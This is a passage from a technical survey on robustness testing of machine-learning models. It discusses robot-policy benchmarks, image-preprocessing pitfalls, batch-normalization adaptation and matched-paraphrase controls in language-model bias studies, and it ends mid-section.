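The third row is a borderline case for a test of a frozen model, because rounding a policy's weights to save memory arguably produces a different model. In their own experiments, Wibowo and colleagues rounded only the output values from which the policy picks its action. They treat noise added after the policy has chosen a command as a change in dynamics, because *a* stands for the chosen command. Chen and colleagues list the same noise separately as an action shift, so comparing results from the two frameworks requires checking which convention applies.

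Changes in appearance are also harder to classify than they seem. Wibowo and colleagues treat a table that has a new colour throughout the episode as a different starting state, and lights that move during the episode as different dynamics. Moving the camera changes the observation mechanism. All three alter the images, but a policy can handle them very differently. PIE-G is a method for training policies from camera images. On simulated robot-hand tasks, its success rate fell by about 24% relative to its clean value under mild colour changes and 30% under strong ones. The drops were 23% and 35% for moving backgrounds and lights, and 17% and 81% for camera changes. These figures are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues read the clean scores off published graphs, but the jump for the camera is far too large for reading errors to explain.

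Movement is a distribution shift only if it differs from the movement in training. If the mugs in training arrived on a conveyor belt at a steady speed, testing at that speed leaves the dynamics unchanged, but a faster belt changes them.

An observer cannot always tell which mechanism has changed. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts on the left side with probability 0.7. After a shift, it starts on the left with probability 0.3 and its camera shows a mirror image. The camera shows "left" 70% of the time in both cases, so the first images give no sign of either change. The agent's later movements may reveal the mirroring. An evaluator who makes the change deliberately already knows which mechanism changed.

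The same categories apply to a language model that uses software tools. An evaluator could start it with different files, garble the text a tool returns, run the model at lower numerical precision, make a command behave differently, or change the program that grades the result. A garbled reply from a tool can lead the model to delete the wrong file, and the project stays damaged even if later replies are accurate.

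### Why a new reward cannot change a frozen policy's actions

During training, the reward determines how the policy's weights change, but it no longer affects the policy once the evaluator freezes the weights. The policy chooses its action from the observation, and the next state depends on the current state and the action. The reward is the last factor in the factorization, and no other factor depends on it. With the same random draws, changing the reward rule therefore changes the recorded score but none of the arm's movements.

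The argument assumes that the policy's input does not include past rewards. Some policies use a record of their recent interactions to adjust their behaviour without changing their weights, which Wibowo and colleagues count as adaptation.

Chen and colleagues normally perturb only frozen policies, but they apply noisy, biased or delayed rewards during training and then test the finished policy on the unperturbed task. In the reward-delay experiments, they withhold the reward and deliver the accumulated sum every 4, 16, 32 or 64 steps. Delays in sensing or movement can be tested on a frozen policy because they change what it sees or when its commands take effect.

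These exceptions test a training method rather than a trained policy, and mixing the two kinds of result can mislead. Wibowo and colleagues collect some results from Robust-Gymnasium, an earlier benchmark, on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. A policy trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, scored 5,751 without noise.

| Where the noise was added | When | Score at noise level 0.10 | Score at noise level 0.15 |
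|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | During testing | 901 | 616 |
| Actions | During testing | 3,790 | 3,072 |
| Rewards | During training | 6,812 | 6,351 |

The noise levels are standard deviations. The first two rows show how much noise lowers a single policy's scores. The scores in the last row come from policies trained separately from the baseline. Training runs can differ even with the same setup, so the runner's higher scores with noisy rewards don't establish that the noise helped. As with image corruptions, equal noise levels in the first two rows may not be equally severe.

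### RobustRLlib's main findings

RobustRLlib has 273 perturbation configurations. Of these, 220 belong to its main comparison, 44 vary where a single disturbance occurs and what form it takes, and nine belong to a group that includes combined disturbances. The main comparison covers 14 robust training algorithms and six standard ones on simulated walkers, robot hands and arms, mazes and vehicles. Chen and colleagues trained most algorithms with five seeds and ran 20 episodes per condition. They grouped the perturbations into four levels of strength. For the walkers, the mildest changes gravity by 10% in either direction and the strongest by 40%.

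The robust algorithms outscored the standard ones at every level, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest to 5.1 at the strongest, where a user would most want the advantage. On this scale, 0 is usually the score of a policy that acts at random and 100 that of a good reference policy.

Some of the robust algorithms' lead comes from the ordinary algorithms they build on. Methods that learn a generative model of how the world responds, and use its predictions in training, beat the standard average by 9.8 points, but they beat the same base algorithm without the generative model by only 2.5 points (95% interval −0.3 to 4.9). Methods that practise in a simulator with varied physics or an added opposing force beat their own base algorithms by 6.6 points (interval 3.8 to 9.6), which is much stronger evidence that the robust technique itself helps.

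An algorithm's intended purpose only partly predicted where it would do well. DR-SAC, which trains under randomly varied physics, led the comparison under changed dynamics and also under delays. ATLA-SA-PPO, which trains against an opponent that corrupts its observations, led under both observation and action disturbances. Its lead may be partly due to longer training. Chen and colleagues kept its published settings, so it had about 5 million training steps, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO.

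The effect of a disturbance also depended on the task. In the two tasks where Chen and colleagues also combined disturbances, changed dynamics lowered scores the most, but the second most damaging change differed. On Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot that has to keep its balance, delays cut the score by about two-thirds. Actions in that test were delayed by one or two control steps, or 8 to 16 milliseconds. A late command makes a hopping robot fall, whereas an arm pushing an object may only finish later. On the pushing task, moving the goal cut the score by about a quarter. When Chen and colleagues applied all the disturbances together, their strongest algorithms fell below half of their undisturbed scores on both tasks.

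They also checked for strain on the robot in a simulated drawer-opening task, where two training methods both reached about 99.6% success under changed conditions. The first method kept the robot's joints within the permitted strain budget in 84% of episodes, and the second in none. Success rates alone would not have shown this difference, although the second method might soon break a real arm.

### Seven changes to a robot's surroundings

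Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of them. It started from LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks that several of the models completed more than 95% of the time, and changed one of seven factors at a time. The table shows the results for OpenVLA-OFT, which succeeded 97.1% of the time on the unchanged tasks, and the average drop in success rate across all ten models.

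| Factor | What changes | OpenVLA-OFT success (%) | Average loss, ten models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Position, direction or distance of the outside camera | 59.7 | 62.1 |
| Robot | The arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 60.1 |
| Image noise | Several kinds of blur, and fog | 76.7 | 39.8 |
| Layout | Extra objects, or a moved target | 77.1 | 29.7 |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 85.8 | 29.6 |
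| Language | Reworded instructions | 81.5 | 25.3 |
| Background | Textures of walls, floor and tabletop | 92.4 | 23.1 |

The ranking depends partly on how large Fei and colleagues made each change. They describe the camera changes as modest, but some move the camera to twice its original distance or swing it far around the scene. A small bump to a tripod would probably do less harm.

OpenVLA-OFT also has an advantage in the camera test because it receives a second view from a camera on the robot's wrist, and the perturbation moves only the outside camera. A version trained without the wrist view fell from 95.3% to 16.8%. When Fei and colleagues replaced the images from both cameras with black frames, success fell almost to zero. With only the outside camera's images blacked out, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of episodes. A policy that seems robust to a moved outside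 camera may therefore be relying on the wrist camera.

When the layout factor was split in two, adding objects to the table hardly affected five of the models, including π0 and UniVLA, but moving the target caused large losses in performance. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had learned where the target usually is rather than what it is. This explanation is reasonable, though a policy could also recognise the target in its new place but lack the skill to reach it.

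After further training on more than 20,000 successful runs under varied conditions, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on the final benchmark rose from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with changed starting poses. The new training data included many camera positions, some only about 5° from those in the test, but no changed starting poses. As with image corruptions, the model improved most on the kind of change in its training data.

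Real disturbances often occur together, so Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes, with 2,000 runs per pair. Let S be the success rate without changes, A and B the rates with each change alone, and C the rate with both. If each change removed the same fraction of successes whether or not the other was present, C × S would equal A × B. For example, if S is 100%, A is 80% and B is 60%, the expected C is 48%. Fei and colleagues use a covariance among successful runs, which is negative exactly when C × S is less than A × B. It was consistently negative, so testing each change separately overestimates how well the policy handles several at once.

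Newer models also fail unevenly. In RobustRLlib, Chen and colleagues tested π0.5, a successor to π0, on a simulated task in which two arms insert a battery into a computer mouse. At the strongest settings, it kept 95% of its clean performance under changed gravity but only 33% under blur. The blur changed the images by 13%, while a brightness change about seven times as large had almost no effect on performance. These scores measure how closely the arms followed a recorded demonstration, not how often they inserted the battery.

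### Policies that ignore their instructions

Rewording the instructions lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by 15.6 points, much less than moving the camera or the arm did. Some rewordings were quite elaborate. In one, the plate became a "flat surface used for holding food" and the stove an area for adjusting cooking heat. A model that can follow such instructions would seem to understand language well.

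Fei and colleagues considered three explanations. OpenVLA-OFT might understand the new wording, pick out a few familiar keywords, or ignore the instruction and work out the task from the images. They thought the keyword explanation unlikely because replacing object names with descriptions removed the keywords but did little harm to performance. They ran two further tests to decide between the other two explanations.

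In the blank-instruction test, OpenVLA-OFT attempted LIBERO's four groups of tasks without any text. Its success rate stayed about the same on the object group, where the robot has to pick up a particular item, and dropped significantly only on the group of long tasks. The model therefore didn't need the instruction for most of the tasks, presumably because it could tell from the scene what it had been trained to do there.

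Fei and colleagues used the replaced-goal test to check whether a model that can succeed without an instruction still follows one when given it. They kept the scene the same but named a different object in it, changing "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", and updated the success criterion to match. Success fell almost to zero across the models, with an especially steep fall for OpenVLA-OFT. The recordings showed the arm carrying out the original task. When told to pick up the butter, it picked up the alphabet soup, and when told to pick up the tomato sauce in another scene, it picked up the butter.

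Together, the two tests show that OpenVLA-OFT was stable under rewording largely because it ignored the words. This is not true of every model and task. OpenVLA-OFT needed its instructions for the long tasks, and the older OpenVLA fell from 76.5% to 26.8% when the wording changed, so it was not ignoring the text entirely.

The problem affects any perturbation that should leave the answer unchanged. A classifier that calls every picture a dog is perfectly stable under blur, but its low clean accuracy shows that it is faulty. OpenVLA-OFT had a clean score of 97.1%, so its ordinary results did not reveal the problem. An evaluator who measures stability under harmless rewording should therefore also include instructions that change the task, and check that the robot's behaviour changes too.

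### Changes that arrive while the robot is moving

LIBERO-Plus changes the camera or lighting before the robot starts. In a kitchen, though, someone may bump the table while the arm is reaching for a cup. LIBERO-MAX, another benchmark, tests such mid-task changes by running each task twice, with identical actions until just before the grasp, and then changing the scene in one run. All 14 policies tested lost between 11 and 26 percentage points.

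Such a comparison cannot show why the policy fails. The changed scene might be harder from any starting point, or the interruption might do the damage by catching the robot with outdated plans. Interruption could even help, because a robot that is halfway to the cup has less left to do. Pakdamansavoji (2026), in *CALVIN-MAX*, separates these effects with a third run. The tests use CALVIN, a simulator in which a robot carries out chains of five instructions at a table. Each case changes something during one instruction in a chain, and the policy goes through it three times:

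- In the Base run, nothing changes.
- In the Pre run, the change is in place when the affected instruction begins.
- In the Mid run, the same change arrives once the robot is moving, usually when the gripper comes within 6 centimetres of the relevant object.

All three runs share the same actions up to the start of the affected instruction. If Y stands for the success rate on that instruction, the total effect splits exactly:

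Y(Mid) − Y(Base) = [Y(Pre) − Y(Base)] + [Y(Mid) − Y(Pre)]

The first bracket is the drop in success from working in the changed world, and the second is the effect of the timing. For example, in the camera-shift test, X-VLA, one of the ten policies tested, succeeded in 82.8% of Base runs, 49.4% of Pre runs and 63.8% of Mid runs. The changed view lowered its success rate by 33.4 points, and meeting the change partway through raised it by 14.4. Comparing only Base and Mid would have shown the net loss of 19.0 points but not these two separate effects.

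### Null runs and cases where nothing could change

The split is meaningful only if the runs are identical before the change. Restoring a saved scene in CALVIN can shift objects by up to a centimetre, so Pakdamansavoji instead starts every run in a fresh copy of the simulator and replays the recorded actions from the beginning. Pakdamansavoji checked this method with 293 null runs, which followed the same procedure but had no change at the end. Of these, 283 matched the original bit for bit, and 290 had the same result on every instruction. About 1% of null runs therefore changed an outcome, which is small compared with the losses that CALVIN-MAX measures.

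Moving an object can also cause scoring errors. CALVIN judges whether an instruction was carried out by comparing the current scene with the scene at the start of the instruction, so if an evaluator moves a block by 6 centimetres, the simulator may record a successful push. Pakdamansavoji updates the stored starting scene with the block's new position. In a trial with a 12-centimetre move, this correction removed the false success.

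Some planned changes never happen, because the robot fails an earlier instruction or the simulator finds no valid place for a moved block. CALVIN-MAX keeps these cases and gives Pre and Mid the same result as Base. Dropping them would leave each policy with a different set of cases, selected by its own earlier successes. Keeping them makes the average loss smaller, because the change occurred in only 45% to 81% of a policy's main cases. For example, a push on the arm lowered success by 4.2 points over all assigned cases (95% interval 2.2 to 6.5) and by 5.6 points where the push took place (2.7 to 8.8). The first figure is fairer for comparing policies because it uses a common set of cases, while the second is closer to the effect of a push.

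A change might also make the task impossible, and then the policy's failure would not be evidence about its robustness. One author looked at 400 cases without seeing the results, and judged 398 feasible and two unclear. The check covered one policy and had only one judge, but there was no sign that impossible tasks explain the losses.

### What the timing changed

CALVIN-MAX contains 7,828 cases. Pakdamansavoji formed the hypotheses on a small subset and fixed them before testing each of ten released policies on 1,526 other cases. The table gives success rates on the affected instruction for the eight main changes.

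| Policy | Base (%) | Pre (%) | Mid (%) | Changed-world effect | Timing effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOWER | 92.7 | 84.6 | 88.2 | −8.1 | +3.6 | −4.6 |
| X-VLA | 81.8 | 69.6 | 73.2 | −12.2 | +3.6 | −8.6 |
| π0.5 | 75.0 | 69.0 | 70.0 | −6.0 | +1.0 | −5.0 |
| GR-1 | 66.5 | 53.4 | 56.6 | −13.1 | +3.2 | −9.9 |
| RoboFlamingo | 51.4 | 44.7 | 47.0 | −6.7 | +2.3 | −4.4 |
| Average of all ten | 69.9 | 60.5 | 63.0 | −9.3 | +2.4 | −6.9 |

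Effects are in percentage points, and some differ by 0.1 from the differences between the rounded success rates. Every policy succeeded less often with the change, but did better when it came partway through than when it was there from the start. RoboFlamingo's total loss is the smallest of the ten, but it also succeeded far less often than FLOWER without the change.

The effect of timing depends on the kind of change, which the average does not show. Five of the eight main changes affect what the robot sees: a shifted camera, sensor noise, new lighting, new colours and extra objects. The drop in performance from these was 5.4 points smaller when they arrived mid-motion (95% interval 4.3 to 6.4). The other three move the target, move the place where an object should go, or add an obstacle. Pakdamansavoji grouped these with pushes on the arm and dropped blocks, and found no detectable timing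 effect for the group, with an estimate of −0.6 points (−2.2 to +0.9). This interval does not rule out a small harm from the interruption.

The main hypothesis concerned the gap between the two groups, which was 6.0 points (4.1 to 7.9). The gap was positive for all ten policies but individually significant for only four, so the evidence is much stronger for the ten together than for any one policy. In the subset used to form the hypotheses, the gap was 9.3 points. Estimates often shrink like this on new cases because researchers tend to pursue the patterns that happen to look largest.

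Pakdamansavoji tested whether a bad view does less harm halfway through a movement because the robot has already made progress. In an extra run, the view changed mid-motion and the simulator then returned the arm and the policy's memory to the start of the instruction. All ten policies did worse after this rewind than in the ordinary Mid run, by 3.0 to 20.4 points. This supports the explanation that a robot close to its target has less left to do with the bad view.

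If progress were the whole explanation, the rewound run should match Pre, but it came within the preset margin of 3 points for only three policies. Much of the remaining gap seems to come from the time limit. Pre has 360 steps for the instruction, while a typical rewound run had already used 28 to 66 of them. Reducing Pre's limit to match shrank the largest gap, for 3D Diffuser Actor, from 12.4 points to 1.3. This result fits the explanation, though the check was not part of the original plan.

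Progress is less useful when the target moves. The recordings also suggest that these policies do not simply go to the target's old position. After a target moved, the gripper turned towards its new position within a few steps, in failed runs as well as successful ones, so most failures in CALVIN-MAX came after the robot had begun to respond. Only 27 of 150 failures passed through the old position. Fei and colleagues suspected memorised positions instead, but they studied different policies and tasks.

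Revising the instruction was the only change that clearly did more harm when made mid-motion, by 9.4 points (3.6 to 16.4) over 230 exploratory cases. Progress towards the old goal may be useless, or even a hindrance, once the goal changes.

The change also made policies less likely to complete the next instruction, a loss that a test stopping after one instruction would have missed. Among cases where a policy completed the affected instruction in both Base and Mid, its success rate on the next one was 5.0 to 16.8 points lower in Mid. In an exploratory comparison of cases where all three runs completed the affected instruction, success rates on the next one were 85.5% in Base, 78.0% in Pre and 77.5% in Mid. The similar rates in Pre and Mid suggest that the loss came from the changed world, which stayed in place, and not from the interruption.

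## Checking that the perturbation caused the change

A model's score can fall in a perturbation test for reasons other than the perturbation. The software that prepares the inputs may have treated the original and perturbed sets differently, the model may have adapted to the perturbed inputs, or its answers may vary that much without any perturbation. CALVIN-MAX's null runs checked for the last of these in robots. Tests of image and language models need similar checks.

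### Hidden changes in the pipeline

Before a photograph reaches a classifier, software decodes the file into pixels, resizes and crops the picture, and rescales the pixel values. If these steps differ between the clean and perturbed images, the difference in score includes their effect as well as the perturbation's.

*SysNoise* (2023) reports that common software libraries decode the same JPEG file into slightly different pixels, partly because some use a faster and less exact calculation. Accuracy drops when the decoder differs from the one used in training. In *MLModelScope* (2020), leaving out the usual centre crop changed the accuracy of well-known ImageNet models by 1.45 to 7.5 percentage points. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) gives examples where a classifier's predictions for an image change with the resizing method or with the order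 of two routine number conversions.

ImageNet-C images are already resized and cropped, so the standard ImageNet preprocessing resizes and crops them a second time. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) notes that some earlier studies made this mistake, which loses detail and makes the comparison with clean images inconsistent.

Resizing an image in several steps can also produce a different result from resizing it once. Shocher (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, reduced 50 photographs from 2,047 pixels across to 255, both directly and in five steps. With common software, using five steps changed between 2% and 34% of ResNet-18's top predictions, depending on the program and method. Shocher did not compare the predictions with correct labels, so the changed ones are not necessarily errors.

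File compression can have an even larger effect. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) tested an Inception v3 classifier trained on noisy images. Under ImageNet-C's strongest Gaussian noise, it classified 57% of images correctly when the software added the noise in memory, but only 10% when the images came from the released JPEG files with the same corruption. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

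Compression also changed which model looked better. In the lightest fog, the noise-trained classifier did worse than an ordinary one when the fog was added in memory (65.1% against 67.3%), but better on the JPEG files (62.9% against 61.3%). Taori and colleagues therefore score the in-memory and stored versions of each corruption separately. An evaluator who has to store the perturbed images can save the clean ones in the same way, so both runs include compression. Even then, compression may damage a noisy picture more than a smooth one.

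### Why mismatched normalization is itself a shift

Most image models receive normalized pixel values instead of raw brightness. For each colour, the software computes

z = (x − m) / s

where x is the brightness from 0 to 1, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of that colour in the training images. In their CIFAR-10-C test, Mahfoozi and colleagues used the training constants for the corrupted images as well. They warn that any mismatch would introduce a shift of its own and confound the effect of the corruption.

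Suppose a program mistakenly uses ImageNet's constants for a CIFAR-10 model. For blue, the correct m and s are 0.4465 and 0.2616, while ImageNet's are 0.406 and 0.225. A blue value of 0.8 then becomes 1.75 instead of 1.35. The correct constants would give 1.75 for a blue value of about 0.90. The mistake therefore has the same effect as editing every picture to raise its blue contrast by 16% and change its brightness. Red and green contrast rises by only 8% or 9%, so the colours change too. The labels still apply, so this is a covariate shift.

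If a mistake distorts the image colours only in the perturbed run, the harm it does to the score adds to that of the perturbation. If it distorts them in both runs, subtracting one score from the other may not remove its effect, because blur may affect a model's performance differently when the wrong colours have already lowered it.

Recalculating m and s on the perturbed images causes the opposite problem. Suppose the perturbation adds 0.1 to every pixel and no pixel reaches the limit of 1. The mean also rises by 0.1, so subtracting it cancels the perturbation exactly. The model would appear perfectly robust to brightness because its input had not changed.

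### Prompts, settings and hosted models

For a language model, the pipeline includes the prompt template (the fixed text around each question) and the decoding settings, which control how the model picks its words. For example, a higher temperature setting makes the choice more random. The template and decoding settings should be identical in the clean and perturbed runs.

Adding a seemingly irrelevant sentence to the template can change a model's output. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-2 Large, an old language model, whether patients should receive pain treatment. Putting "This patient record has been reviewed." before each case significantly changed the average probability of refusing treatment for all eight patient groups, which were defined by race and gender. The original template was also hard to establish, because the paper that introduced these cases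 describes three worked examples in the prompt but its code uses only two.

If a model is available only through an online interface, the provider may update it between the clean run and the perturbed run, and the evaluator cannot inspect the weights to find out. Alternating clean and perturbed requests in one session spreads the effect of any update across both conditions. Repeating some clean requests at the end can also reveal a change, provided the evaluator knows how much the answers normally vary.

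### Models that are not fully frozen

A model's answers can depend on values that change even when its weights are fixed. Many image classifiers use batch normalization, which applies a calculation like the one above inside the network. Each layer produces feature maps, grids of numbers that show how strongly a visual pattern appears in each part of the picture. Batch normalization subtracts a mean μ from each map and divides by a standard deviation σ. During training, the software calculates μ and σ from the current batch of images, but during testing it normally uses averages saved from training.

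Corrupted images produce feature maps with different means and spreads, so the batch normalization statistics saved during training no longer fit, and later layers receive numbers outside their usual range. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, recalculated the statistics on ImageNet-C images without using labels or changing any learned weights. ResNet-50's mean corruption error (lower is better) fell from 76.7% to 62.2%, and its accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%.

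With only a few test images, the new statistics are unreliable, so Schneider and colleagues blend them with the old ones:

μ = [N / (N + n)] μ_train + [n / (N + n)] μ_test

They blend the variances in the same way. Here n is the number of test images, and N sets how many images the training statistics count for. If N is 16 and n is 8, the training statistics get two-thirds of the weight. Using just one corrupted image lowered ResNet-50's error to 71.4%, and using eight lowered it to 65.0%. A separate study, *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.2% to 48.7% by the same means and found that about 32 images were enough for a large gain.

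An evaluator can also recalculate the statistics by accident. Software for neural networks usually has a training mode and an evaluation mode, and a model left in training mode calculates its statistics from each test batch. Its score then depends on how the evaluator groups the images. Schneider and colleagues found that recalculation only lowered ResNet-50's error from 61.1% to 60.9% when they shuffled all the corruptions together. The same mistake could raise accuracy by around ten points in a test that runs one corruption at a time, but barely change it in a test that mixes them. To check for this mistake, the evaluator can classify an image alone and then in a batch with others. A frozen model should give the same output both times, apart from rounding differences.

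### Why report both figures

Schneider and colleagues recommend reporting both the frozen and the adapted score, rather than treating the second as a correction of the first, because they measure performance in different situations. The frozen score measures how well a model handles an isolated corrupted image, while the adapted score measures how well it does once the system has received a certain number of unlabelled images with the same corruption, as soon happens with a fixed camera.

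Adapting the model can change which training method looks best. Without adaptation, ANT has a lower mean corruption error than AugMix (63.4% against 65.3%), but with adaptation AugMix has the lower error (51.0% against 53.6%). Someone choosing a classifier for a fixed factory camera could pick the wrong one by looking only at the scores without adaptation.

ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, and corruption lowers its accuracy by about 37 points on average. Using new statistics recovers 11.5 of those points, or nearly a third, so the network could evidently still find useful features in many pictures it had misclassified. Schneider and colleagues conclude that changes in the means and variances of the features can explain most of the loss, but recovering a third of it is weak support for such a strong claim.

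Recalculation does not always help. It brought no improvement on ImageNetV2, where the images have no common fault to correct. It made a large classifier pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images slightly worse, raising its error from 45.7% to 47.3%. Many newer models do not use batch normalization. Evaluators should therefore report an adapted score with the number of images they used and how they grouped them.

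### Null runs and matched edits

Even with a fixed pipeline and a frozen model, some answers may change for reasons unrelated to the factor under study. Three comparisons, each stricter than the last, help to separate these reasons:

- A null run, with nothing changed, shows how much the answers vary by chance.
- In a matched harmless edit, the evaluator changes about as much of the input as the real perturbation does, but in a way that should not matter. This measures the model's general sensitivity to changes of that size.
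- In the targeted edit, the evaluator changes the factor of interest, such as the gender of a patient.

The comparison a test needs depends on the claim. A null run is enough to support the claim that blur lowers a classifier's accuracy. The claim that the classifier is especially sensitive to blur also needs a matched edit, because any equally large change to the pixels might lower accuracy as much.

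Shocher used a matched edit to interpret the effect of resizing in steps. For each picture, Shocher measured the average difference in pixel values between the five-step version and the direct one, then added random noise of the same size to the direct version. With one popular resizing method, five-step resizing and noise each changed 6.0% of ResNet-18's predictions. With another method, five-step resizing changed 34.0% of predictions and noise changed 49.6%. Five-step resizing alters predictions, but there is no sign that classifiers are unusually fragile to it. The match is imperfect because noise and resizing spread their changes over the picture differently.

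### A gender swap and a paraphrase

Yang and colleagues argue that many studies of language models skip the matched edit. A typical study changes one detail in a prompt, such as a patient's gender, and attributes any change in the answers to that detail. But the edit also changes the wording, and language models react even to harmless wording changes. In causal inference terms, the edit is a compound treatment because it combines the factor of interest with a particular way of expressing it.

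Their first example uses 919 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. They kept only questions about diagnosis in which the patient's gender should not matter. They swapped all gendered words, so that "he" became "she", and tested an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The model changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions. On its own, this looks like evidence of serious gender bias.

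They then left the gender alone and had another language model paraphrase one random sentence in each question, changing about the same share of tokens as the gender swap had. The answers changed for 14.1% of the questions. This differs from the gender swap result by about seven questions out of 919, a gap that could easily have arisen by chance. A larger model with 70 billion parameters changed fewer answers, 7.4% after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. That difference was small but statistically significant, so the larger model did show some sensitivity to gender beyond the effect of rewording.

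Matching the size of the edits being compared is important because larger paraphrases change more answers. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of altered tokens from 5% to 60%, the proportion of answers that changed on one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a complete rewrite would therefore make the swap look harmless.

### Reanalysing a medical benchmark

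Yang and colleagues then returned to MedPerturb, which had reported that gender and writing style influence language models more than they influence human experts. MedPerturb has 100 patient descriptions and three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient can manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needs resources such as laboratory tests. Yang and colleagues edited each description in four ways, by swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", or adding colourful language such as exclamations. They tested two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and used five measures of change. The combinations of edit, question, model and measure make 120 tests.

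Only five of the 120 showed a significantly larger effect than the matched paraphrase, and all five involved colourful language and the smaller model. Neither gender edit produced a significant result on any question with either model.

As a null run, they also asked each unchanged question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The table shows in how many of the six combinations of question and model each edit had a significantly larger effect than repetition or paraphrase. A combination counted in the paraphrase column if the effect was significantly larger on at least one of five measures.

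| Edit | Larger effect than repetition | Larger effect than a matched paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Gender removed | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Uncertain phrases | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Colourful language | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

A study with only a null run would have reported 14 effects, but 12 of these disappear in the comparison with a paraphrase. The statistics may explain some of that drop, because the two comparisons use different measures and the paraphrase test is stricter in other ways.

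The result for colourful language also needs some caution. These edits often rewrote more than half of a description, and the paraphrasing model could not always change that much, which makes the effect of the colourful edits look larger by comparison. The gender edits were matched much better, with 196 of 200 paraphrases within half a percentage point of the target.

### How the paired test works

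The test compares two changes to the same question. Let p be the original prompt, p′ the version with the targeted edit, and p″ the paraphrase. For each question i, Yang and colleagues calculate

Δᵢ = d(pᵢ, pᵢ′) − d(pᵢ, pᵢ″)

where d measures how far the model's answer moves. They then test whether the average Δ is greater than zero. Pairing matters because some questions are close calls, on which almost any edit moves the answer. Such a question raises both distances, and the subtraction removes much of the shared part.

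The simplest measure of change is the flip rate, the share of questions on which the final answer changes. It misses shifts in probability that are too small to change the answer. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the model still answers "yes", so the shift doesn't count toward the flip rate.

Yang and colleagues therefore also compare the probabilities themselves. One of their measures is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the model's answer probabilities before and after an edit, and M is their average, then

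JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with KL(P‖M) = Σ P(k) log[P(k) / M(k)]

The sum runs over the possible answers k. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. The fall from 95% to 85% gives about 0.02. This is small, but a consistent change of that size across many questions can be clear evidence of an effect.

The difference is greatest when a model nearly always gives the same answer. The smaller Llama model answered "yes" to 99 of the 100 questions about medical resources, so flips were unlikely. In simulations with effects of known size, the probability-based measures detected moderate effects that the flip rate usually missed. However, they require the model's answer probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide.

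### Checking that the test can find a real effect

A test that rarely detects an effect may be too strict. Yang and colleagues checked this by swapping the patient's gender and asking, "Is this patient male?" The smaller Llama model changed its answer 87% of the time, 84 points more than after a paraphrase. Such a positive control also guards against the problem in LIBERO-Plus's blank-instruction test, where a robot policy seemed stable because it mostly ignored the words. As a negative control, Yang and colleagues made each patient a year older and asked the same question. The effect was not significant on four of the five measures and was borderline on the fifth.

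They also found a real gender bias in Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They asked two Qwen3 models whether each of 4,472 people was a professor or a nurse, then swapped the gendered words. Because they expected the bias to run in a particular direction, they fitted

Δyᵢ = β dᵢ + εᵢ

Here Δy is the difference in the log-odds of "professor" between the swapped biography and its paraphrase, d is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male, and ε is the remaining variation. For the larger model, β was about −0.5, so a swap to female would lower a 50% probability of "professor" to about 38%.

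The models' predictions were usually far more certain than that, so few final answers changed. The larger model's flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher for the gender swap than for the paraphrase. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the flip rate no longer showed a significant bias in the smaller model, while the probability-based measures and β still did.

### Is a paraphrase the right comparison?

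The measured effect of a perturbation can depend on which harmless edit it is compared with. Besides a paraphrase, Yang and colleagues tried putting an irrelevant sentence about a family member before each MedPerturb description. For the larger Llama model and the question about managing at home, colourful language caused 10 points more flips than this sentence, but only 2 points more than a matched paraphrase.

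They reply that the right comparison depends on the study, much as the right control group depends on the experiment. They prefer a matched paraphrase because it suits almost any prompt and accounts for the size of the edit, and they leave a more formal way of choosing a baseline to later work. They mainly argue that a study needs some such comparison. This is a good response to studies that have none, but a result such as "5 of 120" then holds only for the chosen baseline.

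Paraphrases can also change the meaning slightly, for example by making a patient sound less reliable or a symptom more serious. The answers then change for legitimate reasons, which raises the baseline that the targeted edit has to exceed. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret a null result as a failure to distinguish the targeted edit's effect from the paraphrase's, not as proof that the targeted edit has no effect.

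The direction of the changes matters as well as their size. In DiscrimEval, a set of decisions about fictional people, describing a person as Black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of a "yes" by 1.00 on average. None of the 14 demographic changes had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase. But these tests measured only the size of each change, so they don't show whether paraphrases would also shift the decisions consistently in one direction.

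A null result does not make the model safe to use either. The smaller DeepSeek model changed about one in seven of its diagnosis answers when only the patient's gender changed. The comparison with a paraphrase suggests that general sensitivity to wording is the main cause, but the patient would still receive a different answer.

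## Scoring clean and perturbed results

A perturbation test produces two lists of answers to the same items, one from clean inputs and one from perturbed inputs. Evaluators can combine these lists into a score in several ways, and the choice of score can determine which of two models looks more robust.

### Five possible outcomes for each item

Wei and colleagues sort test items into five response states by whether the model is correct in each run and whether its answer changes. The table applies these states to an invented test with 1,000 items.

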